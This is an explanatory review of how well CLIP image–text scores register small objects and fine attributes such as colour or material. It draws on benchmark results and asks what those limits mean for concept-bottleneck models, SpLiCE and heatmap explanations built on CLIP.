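# How well CLIP detects small regions and fine details in images, and what this means for explanations built on it

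## How does CLIP score a phrase against an image, and how does the score become an explanation?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI introduced in 2021. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The other, the text encoder, does the same for a phrase. OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. The similarity between the embeddings of any picture and any phrase then serves as a score for how well the phrase fits the picture. Because this works without a fixed list of categories, people use CLIP and similar models, such as OpenCLIP and SigLIP, to sort and search images and as parts of larger systems.

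Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to show people what a model's output depended on, also use the score to explain a classifier's decisions. If a photo scores high for "a red head" and a classifier names the bird a red-headed woodpecker, the phrase looks like a reason for that label. But CLIP scores the image as a whole, and the head may fill a hundredth of it. The quality of this explanation depends on whether the score registers regions that small and properties as specific as the color of a head.

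### From pixels to an image embedding

Software shrinks and crops the image before the encoder receives it. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard routine, which resizes the shorter side to a target such as 224 pixels and then cuts a 224 × 224 square out of the middle. Cropping removes a quarter of the width of a 4,000 × 3,000 pixel photo, and a bird's head that was 300 pixels wide is about 22 pixels wide after resizing.

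Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, trained image encoders of two designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The vision transformer is the more widely used. Its design comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who borrowed a network built for text and fed it squares of an image in place of words. An image of H × W pixels, cut into squares of P × P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. The encoder flattens each patch into a row of numbers, multiplies the row by a learned matrix E, and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. It also places one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence:

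$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The sequence then passes through 12 or 24 layers. In each layer, an attention step updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and then a small network processes each vector separately. The last layer outputs one vector for each patch, called a patch token, and one class token that doesn't correspond to any patch.

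CLIP keeps only the class token and uses a linear projection to turn it into the image embedding, which has 512 numbers in the smaller transformers and 768 in the larger ones. Merging the whole image into one vector is called pooling. The convolutional versions pool with an attention layer that does much the same job. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the final layer's patch tokens play no part in CLIP's training. A 224 × 224 color image holds 150,528 numbers, but the score can reflect only what is kept in those 512 or 768, so small details can be lost at this step.

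### How many patches does a small object get?

The number after the slash in a model's name is the patch size in pixels. ViT-B/32 is a "base" transformer with 32-pixel patches, and ViT-L/14 is a "large" one with 14-pixel patches. Radford and colleagues trained both, along with ViT-B/16, at 224 × 224 pixels, then trained ViT-L/14 for one more round at 336 × 336.

Relative area is the share of the image that an object or part covers, and it converts directly into patches. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so one percent of it is about 502 pixels, a square roughly 22 pixels on a side.

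| Model | Input size | Patch grid | Share of the image in one patch | Patches' worth of area at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 224 × 224 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 2.0% | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 × 224 | 14 × 14 = 196 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 × 224 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 0.4% | 2.6 |
| ViT-L/14 at higher resolution | 336 × 336 | 24 × 24 = 576 | 0.2% | 5.8 |

In ViT-B/32 the object covers half a patch's area, and the encoder's first operation compresses it and the background in that patch into a single vector. Objects also do not line up with the grid. A 22-pixel square dropped at random on 32-pixel patches lands wholly inside one patch about 9% of the time and otherwise straddles two or four. With 14- or 16-pixel patches, the same square always touches at least four, most of them only in part.

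With smaller patches or larger inputs, a small object covers more patches, but both require more computation. Halving the patch size, for example, quadruples the number of tokens. The number of patches an object covers sets no hard limit on what the encoder can represent, since even half a patch in ViT-B/32 holds about 500 pixels in three color channels, enough for a person to recognize many objects. But when the object is small, few of the vectors entering the network carry any information about it, and the rest carry information about other parts of the image.

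### What the training rewards

The text encoder is a transformer too. It splits a phrase into word fragments, processes them in order, and takes the vector at a marker that closes the phrase as its summary. A second linear projection brings this summary to the same length as the image embedding. The CLIP score of image I and text T is the cosine similarity of their embeddings u and v:

$$S(I,T) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

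It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training used 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of image i with text j in a batch of B pairs. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

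The first term is small when image i scores higher with its own text than with the other texts in the batch. The second is small when text i scores higher with its own image than with the other images. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, controls how much a difference in similarity changes the probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a pairing whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

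The loss rewards whatever distinguishes a caption from the other 32,767 in the batch. Suppose one caption reads "woodpecker on an old oak". If no other caption mentions a woodpecker, registering "woodpecker" is nearly enough, and the color of the head adds almost nothing. Head color would matter if the batch also held a different woodpecker whose caption named its species. Registering something the caption leaves out, such as a nest hole behind the bird, does not directly lower the loss. Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, which would have given it more reason to register detail. That scaled poorly, so they settled on the easier task of "predicting only which text as a whole is paired with which image". As a side effect, distinct objects that people would describe alike, such as two soccer balls or two flowers of one species, had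 almost identical embeddings, which the researchers noticed later while searching their data for duplicates.

The formula has another consequence that matters for explanations. Add the same constant to every score in the batch and the loss does not change. Training therefore settles which of several pairings scores higher, and leaves open what level of score means "yes". For CLIP's original use this is harmless. To classify a photo, one inserts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and picks the phrase with the highest score. Concept detection, meaning the decision whether one particular concept is present in an image, asks for a verdict on a single phrase, and the training supplies no threshold for it. (A concept here is a short phrase that names something visible, like "curved beak".)

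### Small regions and fine attributes

Two difficulties often go by the one name of "fine-grained" recognition.

A wristwatch on one pedestrian in a street photo is a small region. A watch is easy to tell from a bare wrist in a close-up, but hard in the street photo, where it has few pixels and covers only a sliver of a single patch. Telling whether a woodpecker's beak is straight or curved is hard even when the bird fills the frame and the beak covers plenty of patches, because the answer depends on a fine attribute, a property such as color, material or the shape of a part that separates otherwise similar objects. Here the text encoder can fail as well as the image encoder, because "a straight beak" and "a curved beak" differ by one word and their embeddings have to differ enough to reverse the ranking.

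Cropping could help when the region is small, because a crop of the street photo around the wrist gives the watch more patches. It does little for a bird that already fills the frame. Small regions and fine details can also occur together, as with the beak of a bird on the far side of a field, and you can't tell from a wrong score on that photo which of them caused the error. To separate the two effects, a test has to vary the size of one object, or vary the attribute at a constant size.

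### Three explanations of one woodpecker

Suppose a model classifies a photo of a red-headed woodpecker on a tree trunk. CLIP's score can help explain the classification in several ways. The most common is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that first scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to a vector of concept scores and f maps those scores to a class. Their bird model scored 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and used the scores to choose among 200 species. A user can inspect the scores, correct a wrong one, and see how the predicted species changes. Training such a model requires images that people have labeled for every concept. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every photo of a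 species the attributes marked in most photos of that species. A red-headed woodpecker is therefore labeled red-headed in training even when a leaf hides its head. As a result, even without CLIP, a concept score can reflect the species instead of what the photo shows.

CLIP can score any phrase, so the marking is no longer needed. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 write sentences about each class, cut them into short concepts, and removed the class names. Each concept's score is the dot product of its text embedding with the image embedding, and a linear layer learns how much each concept counts for each class. Their selection procedure favors concepts that CLIP scores high for few classes. This criterion measures how well a phrase separates the classes, so a phrase could meet it without naming anything that CLIP can detect in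 the photos.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP one step further back. An ordinary vision network processes the photo, and an added layer learns to reproduce, over the training images, the pattern of CLIP's scores for each concept. They discard concepts that the layer cannot reproduce well, then fit a linear classifier in which most weights are zero and each class keeps some 25 to 35. Every concept score is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data. The contribution of concept j to class i is then a plain product:

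$$\text{contribution}_{ij} = W_{ij} \times (\text{rescaled score of concept } j)$$

For one photo of a red-headed woodpecker, Oikarinen and colleagues show "a red head" as the largest contribution, with "NOT a rosy breast" among the others. Each contribution is a weight multiplied by a rescaled score. In an invented example, a weight of 0.8 on "a red head" and a score of 2.5 contribute 2.0 in favor of the woodpecker. A weight of −0.3 on "a rosy breast" and a score of −1.0 contribute 0.3, also in its favor. The "NOT" means that the phrase's score is below its average over the training photos, which doesn't establish that CLIP detected the color of the breast.

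A CBM explains a classification. The method SpLiCE explains the image embedding itself, by rebuilding it out of words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took 10,000 frequent single words and 5,000 frequent two-word phrases from the captions of a large web dataset and computed the text embedding of each. With these embeddings as the columns of a matrix C, and z as the image embedding, SpLiCE looks for weights w that solve

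$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The first term penalizes the distance between the rebuilt embedding and the real one. The second penalizes the total weight, which drives most weights to zero. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, roughly 5 to 20 words remained. Weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight on a word such as "tiger" has no clear meaning. Image embeddings and text embeddings cluster in separate regions of the space, so before fitting the weights, the researchers subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding, do the same for text, and rescale the results to length 1.

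For the woodpecker, the output might be "woodpecker", "tree trunk", "red" and a few other words, each with a weight. Bhalla and colleagues list conditions that would guarantee such a decomposition: an image contains few concepts, its embedding reflects those concepts and not incidental details such as lighting, the embedding combines concepts by addition, and the image and text encoders agree. They do not claim that these conditions hold exactly.

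A word's absence from the list does not prove that CLIP failed to register what the word describes. If the embedding of "woodpecker" already points partly toward red heads, the penalty on weight favors leaving out "red", even if CLIP registered the color. The list also cannot include phrases longer than two words, such as "slightly curved beak". *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats SpLiCE as a way to interpret a trained model, not as a classifier, though Bhalla and colleagues also trained classifiers on the word weights.

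Neither method says where in the photo the red head is. A heatmap does, by showing how much each region contributed to the score of one phrase. In Grad-ECLIP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, the importance of patch i is

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

The vector $v_i$ holds the information that the last attention layer can take from patch i, and o is that layer's output for the class token. The weight $w_c$ measures how much the CLIP score S would change with channel c of o. The factor $\lambda_i$ measures how closely patch i matches what the class token attends to, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The exact derivation uses the model's own attention weights for $\lambda_i$, but these were so concentrated on a few patches that Zhao and colleagues replaced them with a softer version, which makes their map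 an approximation. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) starts from an exact sum that splits the score into one contribution for each combination of layer, attention head and patch, plus a remainder that belongs to no patch.

A heatmap from ViT-B/16 has only 14 × 14 cells, but it looks finer because software stretches it smoothly over the photo. A head that covers 1% of the image has the area of about two cells. By the last layer, each patch token has also taken in information from the rest of the image, so a cell over the head may be bright because of pixels elsewhere.

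Researchers also use CLIP to name the internal features of vision models. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels individual neurons with concepts from a list. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) extracts features from CLIP itself and names each one with the phrase whose text embedding is closest to it.

### What all of them take for granted

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and they warn that the claim that a model is "interpretable by design" must be tested like any other. A heatmap, for instance, implies that the highlighted parts of the input mattered, and one can check this by erasing those parts and seeing whether the output changes.

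In a CBM, the step from concept scores to species is faithful by construction, since the printed contributions are the numbers that the classifier adds up. However, the names attached to those numbers may not be faithful. "A red head" is a faithful name only if the score has grounding, meaning that it depends on the image region where the concept is visible. A grounded score for "a red head" should fall if the woodpecker's head is painted over, but hardly change if the trunk is painted over instead.

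People who use these methods usually assume that the score is grounded in the feature the phrase names. In *CLIP-QDA*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023) plot the CLIP scores of a set of cat and car photos for the phrase "Pointy-eared". They find two humps in the scores and interpret the lower as images without pointy ears and the higher as images with them. This is the natural interpretation, but in a set of cats and cars, a score that responded to whiskers, fur or a sofa in the background could produce the same two humps.

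CBMs, SpLiCE, heatmaps and automatic names all rely on the assumption that a high score for a phrase reflects visible evidence for it. For the woodpecker, this holds only if the encoder registers the red in a patch or two, pooling carries it into the image embedding, and the score for "a red head" responds to that red rather than to the trunk, the bird's outline or the species.

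## How much worse does CLIP recognize small objects?

Researchers have tested how well CLIP recognizes small objects by searching photo collections for them, by classifying photos in which the object is small, and by putting large and small objects into one picture. CLIP did worse on the small objects in all of these tests, by between one and more than fifty percentage points. Much of this variation seems to depend on what else is in the picture.

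### Searching photos for small objects

*DetailCLIP* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP's search on LVIS, a collection of everyday photos with labels for 1,230 kinds of object, many of them small. (Monsefi and colleagues use the same name for a different method.) For each kind of object, CLIP ranked the photos by their score for its name. If 40 photos contain a bench, Recall@1 is the share of those 40 that appear in the top 40 results, and Recall@5 is the share in the top 200. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on subsets of LVIS, each limited to photos whose largest labeled object covered less than a given fraction of the image.

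| Largest labeled object covers at most | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no limit) | 8.63% | 18.60% |
| 32% | 7.52% | 17.45% |
| 10% | 5.75% | 14.66% |
| 3.2% | 4.92% | 12.16% |
| 1% | 3.98% | 11.48% |

Recall@1 falls gradually from the top row to the bottom, by more than half in total. The average LVIS photo has labels for 3.4 of the 1,230 kinds, so a random ranking of the full collection would reach a Recall@1 of about 0.3%. CLIP does much better than that even when every labeled object covers less than 1% of the photo, although the setting may help. For example, CLIP could match a photo of a dinner table to "fork" without detecting the fork itself.

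Many objects in LVIS photos are unlabeled, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this rules out accurate conclusions about retrieval. If a search for "spoon" finds a photo with an unlabeled spoon, the result counts as an error. A photo with an unlabeled sofa can also end up in the subset meant to contain only small objects. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of labels. With photos from the same source, ViT-B/16 reached 7.5% on the LVIS labels and 40.9% on the 80 kinds of object labeled in COCO, another widely used dataset.

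The trend could also have causes other than size. An elephant rarely covers less than 1% of a photo, so the subsets probably differ in the kinds of objects they contain. Photos without a large object may also be more cluttered.

To get complete labels, Zhang and colleagues rendered artificial scenes from 138 kinds of object, with one to three large objects and more than ten small ones in each. ViT-B/32 reached a Recall@1 of 13.57% when the object was large and 4.43% when it was small. On the full mixture it reached 10.61%, close to the 10% that a random ranking would get, because the average scene contains nearly 14 of the 138 kinds. Chance is also higher for small objects than for large ones, because each scene has many more of them. If the two size tests keep the same mix of objects, chance is about 1.5% for large objects and 8.5% for small ones, so CLIP beats chance only on large objects.

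### Classifying photos by the size of the object

*Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (Saranrittichai, Munoz et al., 2023) compared CLIP's accuracy on 12,419 photos from 919 ImageNet classes with its accuracy on the 2,334 in which the object covers at most 20% of the image. Accuracy fell from 63.6% to 52.8% with the ViT-B/32 model, and by nearly the same amount, from 75.2% to 64.8%, with the larger ViT-L/14.

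Twenty percent of the image is about ten patches in ViT-B/32, far more than the woodpecker's head covers. The loss is already about ten points at that size, so a shortage of patches probably isn't the whole explanation. Saranrittichai and colleagues attribute the loss to the rest of the image. In their example, CLIP mislabels a canoe on a wide stretch of water because the water raises the scores of other water-related classes. Cropping the photo around the canoe lowers those scores, so "canoe" scores highest.

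Their results on bird photos support this account. On CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used for their concept bottleneck model, ViT-B/32's accuracy fell only from 51.8% to 49.6% when the bird covered less than 20% of the image, and ViT-L/14's fell by less than one point. Telling species apart takes finer detail than recognizing a canoe, so if missing pixels were the main problem, accuracy should have fallen more for birds. It probably didn't because all the candidate labels are birds. Branches and sky are only weak evidence for one species over another, whereas water can be strong evidence for a wrong ImageNet class.

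*VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an older test, compared objects across a wider range of sizes. It gave seven models a photo with two texts, one correct and one that named a different object. CLIP preferred the correct text 88.8% of the time for large objects, 81.8% for medium ones and 75.7% for small ones, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy fell more from large to small objects than that of any of the other six models. "Small" meant at most 1,024 pixels in the original photo, and "large" meant more than 9,216. In a photo of 1,024 × 768 pixels, those limits are 0.13% and 1.2% of the area, so a "large" object here can still be tiny by the standards of the other tests. CLIP also scored 12 points lower for objects near the margin than for objects near the center, an effect related to the center bias that Chew and colleagues studied. If small objects are more often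 near the margin, position explains some of the size effect.

All these comparisons use different photos for large and small objects. *ImageNet-E* (2023) edited photos so that the same object appeared at several sizes, so a different mix of objects cannot explain the loss in accuracy. ViT-B/32 classified 74.1% of the original photos correctly, and its accuracy fell by 15.6 points at a size setting of 0.1, 19.7 at 0.08 and 29.1 at 0.05. The patch grid doesn't seem to account for all of the loss, because at the smallest setting CLIP's ViT-B/16 lost 25.3 points while a ViT-B/16 that is not a CLIP model lost 14.5. Giving the object a random new background lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy by 26.4 points, almost as much as shrinking the object to the smallest size.

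### Do larger and newer encoders do better?

Larger encoders recognize more small objects but also more large ones, so the gap between the two can stay the same, as it did in the ImageNet comparison by Saranrittichai and colleagues. The gap narrowed in *ImageNet-E*, where the largest convolutional CLIP encoder tested lost 19.2 points at the smallest object size, ten fewer than ViT-B/32.

*MSTAR* (2025) tested how well several encoders find photos that contain a given piece of small text. It scored them by mean average precision, which is 100% when every matching photo ranks above every non-matching one. CLIP's ViT-L scored 8.1%. SigLIP, trained on 9 billion samples compared with CLIP's 400 million pairs, scored 12.8% in a base version with 512-pixel input and 11.7% in a large version with 384-pixel input. A model designed for the task scored 60.1%, so illegible photos can't explain most of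 the failures. However, the test has no large text for comparison, so the low scores could also come from encoders reading poorly at any size.

Object detectors that use CLIP as their image encoder also do worse on smaller objects. *Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2025) reports an average precision of 15.6 for small objects, 28.2 for medium and 35.6 for large. A detector also has to draw a box around each object, which is harder when the object is small, so size affects these scores more than it affects recognition alone.

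### Large and small objects in one image

Most photos show several objects, which CLIP has to represent in one embedding. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CLIP Under the Microscope* using ComCO, their dataset of about 190,000 images rendered with 3D software, each showing two to five of 72 everyday objects. For the size tests, they made one object larger than the rest and varied its position. They then compared each scene's embedding with those of single-object pictures and noted which object appeared in the most similar picture.

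Abbasi and colleagues compared scenes containing four objects, one of them large, with pictures of single objects. The closest match was the large object in 65% of cases for OpenAI's CLIP and 85% for a version trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. They repeated the test on real COCO photos, once with single-object pictures and once with the objects' names instead.

| Test with four objects | Model | Largest object | Other three objects |
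|---|---|---|---|
| ComCO, nearest picture | OpenAI's CLIP | 65.2% | 17.4%, 8.7%, 8.7% |
| | CLIP trained on LAION | 85.5% | 6.4%, 5.5%, 2.7% |
| | SigLIP | 77.7% | 10.1%, 6.4%, 5.9% |
| COCO, nearest picture | OpenAI's CLIP | 43.0% | 28.8%, 17.1%, 11.0% |
| | CLIP trained on LAION | 39.4% | 28.5%, 17.7%, 14.4% |
| | SigLIP | 36.6% | 28.3%, 20.0%, 15.1% |
| COCO, nearest name | OpenAI's CLIP | 51.5% | 24.9%, 13.7%, 10.0% |
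| | CLIP trained on LAION | 45.5% | 27.0%, 15.9%, 11.6% |
| | SigLIP | 47.1% | 27.1%, 15.1%, 10.7% |

The four percentages in each row add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of the cases in which one of the four objects came out nearest. If size made no difference, each object would get 25%. A share of 8.7% does not mean that CLIP detects a small object 8.7% of the time, because only one object can be nearest in each case, even if the embedding represents all four well.

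The ComCO shares may also rest on very few cases. The unrounded figures for OpenAI's model exactly match 15, 4, 2 and 2 cases out of 23, though a multiple of 23 would fit too. With only 23 cases, the true share of the large object could be from about 45% to 81%. *Analyzing CLIP's Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025), a companion paper, gives 68% for OpenAI's model and 92% for the LAION one. The preference for the large object is clear in every version, but the ranking of the models is unclear. On COCO, OpenAI's model favors the largest object more than the LAION model does.

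In another experiment, Abbasi and colleagues avoided the competition by training a simple classifier to name the large object from the scene's embedding, and a separate one to name each small object. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the classifiers were 99.8% accurate for the large object and 41.3% accurate for the small one in two-object scenes. Guessing among the 72 objects would give 1.4%. The embedding therefore carries information about both objects, but a simple classifier can extract much less about the small one.

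In four-object scenes, accuracy for the small objects was only about 21%. This drop is harder to interpret because the classifier for "small object 2" must also identify which of the three small objects is number two. If the numbering is arbitrary, even a perfect embedding would allow only 33% accuracy.

### Why large objects might dominate

Abbasi and colleagues propose that a large object dominates because it covers more patches and so contributes more to the class token. They took 8,000 scenes with one large and two small objects and added up the attention from the class token to each object's patches. The large object's total was higher. This is consistent with their explanation but is a weak test of it, since a sum over more patches would be larger even if every patch received equal attention. They found the same bias toward large objects in other vision transformers, which suggests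 that CLIP's training is not the only cause.

The text encoder has its own bias, toward the object a caption mentions first. Abbasi and colleagues compared captions listing four objects with captions naming one. For the LAION model, the nearest single-object caption named the first of the four in 64% of cases. Two sentence encoders trained only on text had a slight bias toward the last object.

Abbasi and colleagues trace the text encoder's preference for the first object mentioned to the training captions. In a sample of 200,000 LAION images, most captions mentioned the largest object early. They argue that the image encoder favors large objects, captions name those objects first, and training pulls matching image and text embeddings together, so the text encoder learns to favor the first object. Consistent with this, the text preference grew as a LAION model went from 2 to 10 billion training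 samples. However, people tend to begin a caption with its main subject, and a text encoder could learn to favor the first words from that habit even if the image encoder treated all sizes equally.

Together, the preferences for large objects and for objects mentioned first can make CLIP choose the wrong caption. On ComCO, OpenAI's model chose the correct caption over a false one 99.6% of the time when the correct caption began with the largest object and the false one began with an object missing from the scene. When those two objects came last in their captions, accuracy dropped to 52.2%. On COCO, the same change lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 26.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Concept bottleneck models mostly avoid the word-order problem because each concept is a short phrase about one thing, but the preference for large objects still affects them.

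Abbasi and colleagues also argue mathematically that, under idealized assumptions, the training loss may not penalize encoders for omitting details. Suppose the content of a caption consists of d independent features, and both encoders ignore the same k of them. A matching image and text still have a similarity of 1. As d grows, the similarity between an image and an unrelated text approaches 0, with or without the ignored features. The loss therefore approaches the same value as it would if the encoders kept every feature. The argument doesn't involve object size, so it doesn't predict that encoders will omit small objects in particular.

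### Naming every object in a photo

Using a list of concepts means judging many things about one image. Multi-label recognition does the same with whole objects, since the model has to find every kind of object in a photo, large or small. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on the 80 kinds of object in COCO. Its mean average precision was 36.9%, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary network trained on COCO labels. COCO photos have 2.9 labels on average, but CLIP typically found about one object per photo.

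Part of this result comes from how Chen and colleagues turn scores into predictions. They use a softmax, which converts the scores for all 80 names into probabilities that add up to 1. A high probability for "bus" therefore leaves little for "person", even if both phrases fit the photo well. Two objects can't both exceed 50%, whatever the embedding contains. The paper also reports a starting value of 64.9% for CLIP's labels on COCO, in a table about its training procedure, so the 36.9% isn't a fixed property of CLIP.

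Size alone doesn't explain which objects CLIP recognizes worst. The ten hardest included the computer mouse, the spoon and the toothbrush, but also the refrigerator, while the baseball bat and the clock were among the ten easiest. Chen and colleagues suggest that CLIP responds to the most prominent object and treats the rest as its context. A refrigerator, though large, is often just part of a kitchen. A bat is thin, but the word "bat" fits an image of a baseball field well.

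### Is size itself the cause?

Small objects often appear alongside many others, which alone can lower their scores. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) measured how closely COCO photos match the names of the objects in them. The more objects a photo contains, the lower its average similarity to each object's name. Beyond six to eight objects, the names match the photo about as poorly as they match random noise. But objects also tend to be smaller in photos that contain more of them, so this result doesn't separate the effect of clutter from that of size either.

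*CIVET* (2025) comes closer, by controlling object size and image size separately. Shrinking objects to a quarter of their regular size lowered accuracy in most cases for all the models tested, including CLIP. Enlarging the whole image from 336 to 672 or 1,344 pixels on a side made almost no difference to CLIP, as expected, because the software shrinks every image to the same input size.

That resizing step makes it hard to separate relative area from pixel count. At a fixed input size, an object that covers 1% of the image always gets 1% of the pixels. *CIVET* and *ImageNet-E* show that shrinking an object hurts recognition, but the shrunken object loses both pixels and patches to the background. (Multimodal language models face a similar limit, which *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) measures by how many image tokens an object spans.) An experiment could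 separate area from pixel count by shrinking a woodpecker's head to 22 pixels, then enlarging the blurred copy until it fills the frame. If CLIP recognized the enlarged copy but missed the same head in the full photo, then the 22 pixels must have held enough detail, and the head's small share of the image would be the cause.

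## Can CLIP tell fine attributes apart when the object is large enough to see?

Enlarging the woodpecker's head would help only if CLIP could tell a red head from a brown one. To test this, researchers give CLIP one photo and several captions that name the same object and differ only in its color, material or shape. CLIP is much worse at choosing the right caption than at naming the object, even when the object fills the picture.

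### One true caption and ten false ones

Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues (2023), in *The devil is in the fine-grained details*, built a benchmark called FG-OVD (fine-grained open-vocabulary detection). They started from PACO, a dataset of everyday photos with boxes around the objects and labels for the color, material, pattern and transparency of each object and its parts. A language model turned the labels into a caption, such as "A light grey stone bench". Bianchi and colleagues then made false captions by changing only the attribute words, which might give "a light grey wooden bench".

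Each false caption has one wrong attribute on the Hard level, two on Medium and three on Easy. On Trivial, the false captions describe other objects. Nearly every object comes with ten false captions, so guessing would be right one time in eleven, or 9.1%.

Plain CLIP does barely better than that on Hard. *FG-CLIP* (2025) compared CLIP ViT-B/16 with several fine-tuned versions and found that it chose the true caption for 12.0% of the objects. *FG-CLIP 2* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added newer CLIP-style encoders from Google (SigLIP 2) and Meta (Meta CLIP 2) to the comparison.

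| Level | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Meta CLIP 2 ViT-H/14 | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 ViT-So/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 12.0% | 15.4% | 16.5% | 24.9% | 26.0% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 25.3% | 36.6% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| Easy | 22.2% | 25.7% | 34.7% | 48.7% | 49.9% |
| Trivial | 58.5% | 38.8% | 79.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% |

However, *FG-CLIP* measured the 12% with a different score from CLIP's usual one. It removes the encoder's last attention step, pools the patch features inside the object's box and compares the result with each caption. CLIP's training never matched those features to text. On Trivial, ViT-L/14 picks a caption about some other object 61% of the time and does worse than the smaller ViT-B/16, which suggests that the pooled features are a poor substitute for the image embedding. Some of the errors on Hard probably have the same cause.

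Other errors may be forgivable because people might also disagree about shades of the same color. The benchmark's 29 colors are black, white, and the light, plain and dark shades of nine hues. If the colors in the ten false captions for a brown lamp are drawn evenly from the other 28, there is a 60% chance that at least one caption contains "light brown" or "dark brown".

The captions that CLIP learned from seem to be part of the problem. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *β-CLIP*, continued CLIP's ordinary training on long, detailed captions, and ViT-B/16's accuracy on Hard rose from 12.0% to 22.0%. But Long-CLIP, another model trained on captions from the same collection, scored only 9.2%, so detailed captions don't guarantee an improvement. (Training on captions of single regions, together with false captions like those in the benchmark, raised accuracy to 46.1%.)

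### Is the attribute missing, or does the comparison ignore it?

In a second study, *Is CLIP the main roadblock for fine-grained open-world perception?*, Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues (2024) cut each object out of its photo and gave CLIP the crop. Small size can then explain an error only if the attribute belongs to a small part of the object or the crop is blurry.

On the Hard set, the true caption ranked about fourth out of eleven on average, where a random order would put it sixth. The full benchmark also has separate sets for color, material, pattern and transparency, some with fewer false captions. Across all eight sets, ViT-B/16 ranked the true caption 2.98 on average, compared with 1 for a perfect model and about 5.3 for a random order.

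CLIP did better on color than on material and pattern. Bianchi and colleagues point out that captions on the web mention color more often. Zhao and colleagues found a similar order in their heatmaps, which located the right object best for color words, less well for shape and material words, and worst for size and position words.

An attribute may fail to affect the score because the embedding doesn't contain it, or because the cosine similarity gives it too little weight. To see how the second can happen, take an image embedding u and two caption embeddings v and v′, all of length 1. The difference between the two scores is

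$$u \cdot v - u \cdot v' = u \cdot (v - v')$$

When the captions differ by one word, v − v′ is usually short. If its direction also differs from the direction in which image embeddings change with color, the color of the bench hardly affects which caption scores higher, even though both embeddings encode the color.

Bianchi and colleagues tested this by leaving both encoders unchanged and training a new comparison on top of them. In its simplest form, the new score passes each embedding through a linear map first:

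$$S(u,v) = \cos(W_u u + b_u,\; W_v v + b_v)$$

They trained the maps on ordinary COCO captions and then on FG-OVD's training set, with a loss that reaches zero only when the true caption outscores every false one by at least 0.05. The average rank of the true caption improved from 2.98 to 1.46.

Mapping only the text embeddings gave almost the same result, 1.57. In that version the image embeddings are exactly CLIP's own, so they must already have contained much of the information about color and material. Mapping only the image embeddings gave 1.54, which implies that the text embeddings also distinguish the captions. For cropped objects, then, much of the failure lies in the comparison. (How each encoder binds an attribute to its object is a further problem.)

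With both maps, the new comparison ranked the correct caption first for 37.1% of COCO photos, down from 41.5% with plain CLIP. Searching for photos by caption improved from 22.6% to 35.6%, but the maps had been trained on COCO captions.

Part of the gain might come from the captions alone. Random swaps produce some implausible captions, which might describe, for example, a refrigerator made of wool, and the maps could learn to lower the scores of such captions for every image. Ranking the captions without the photo would show how much this contributes.

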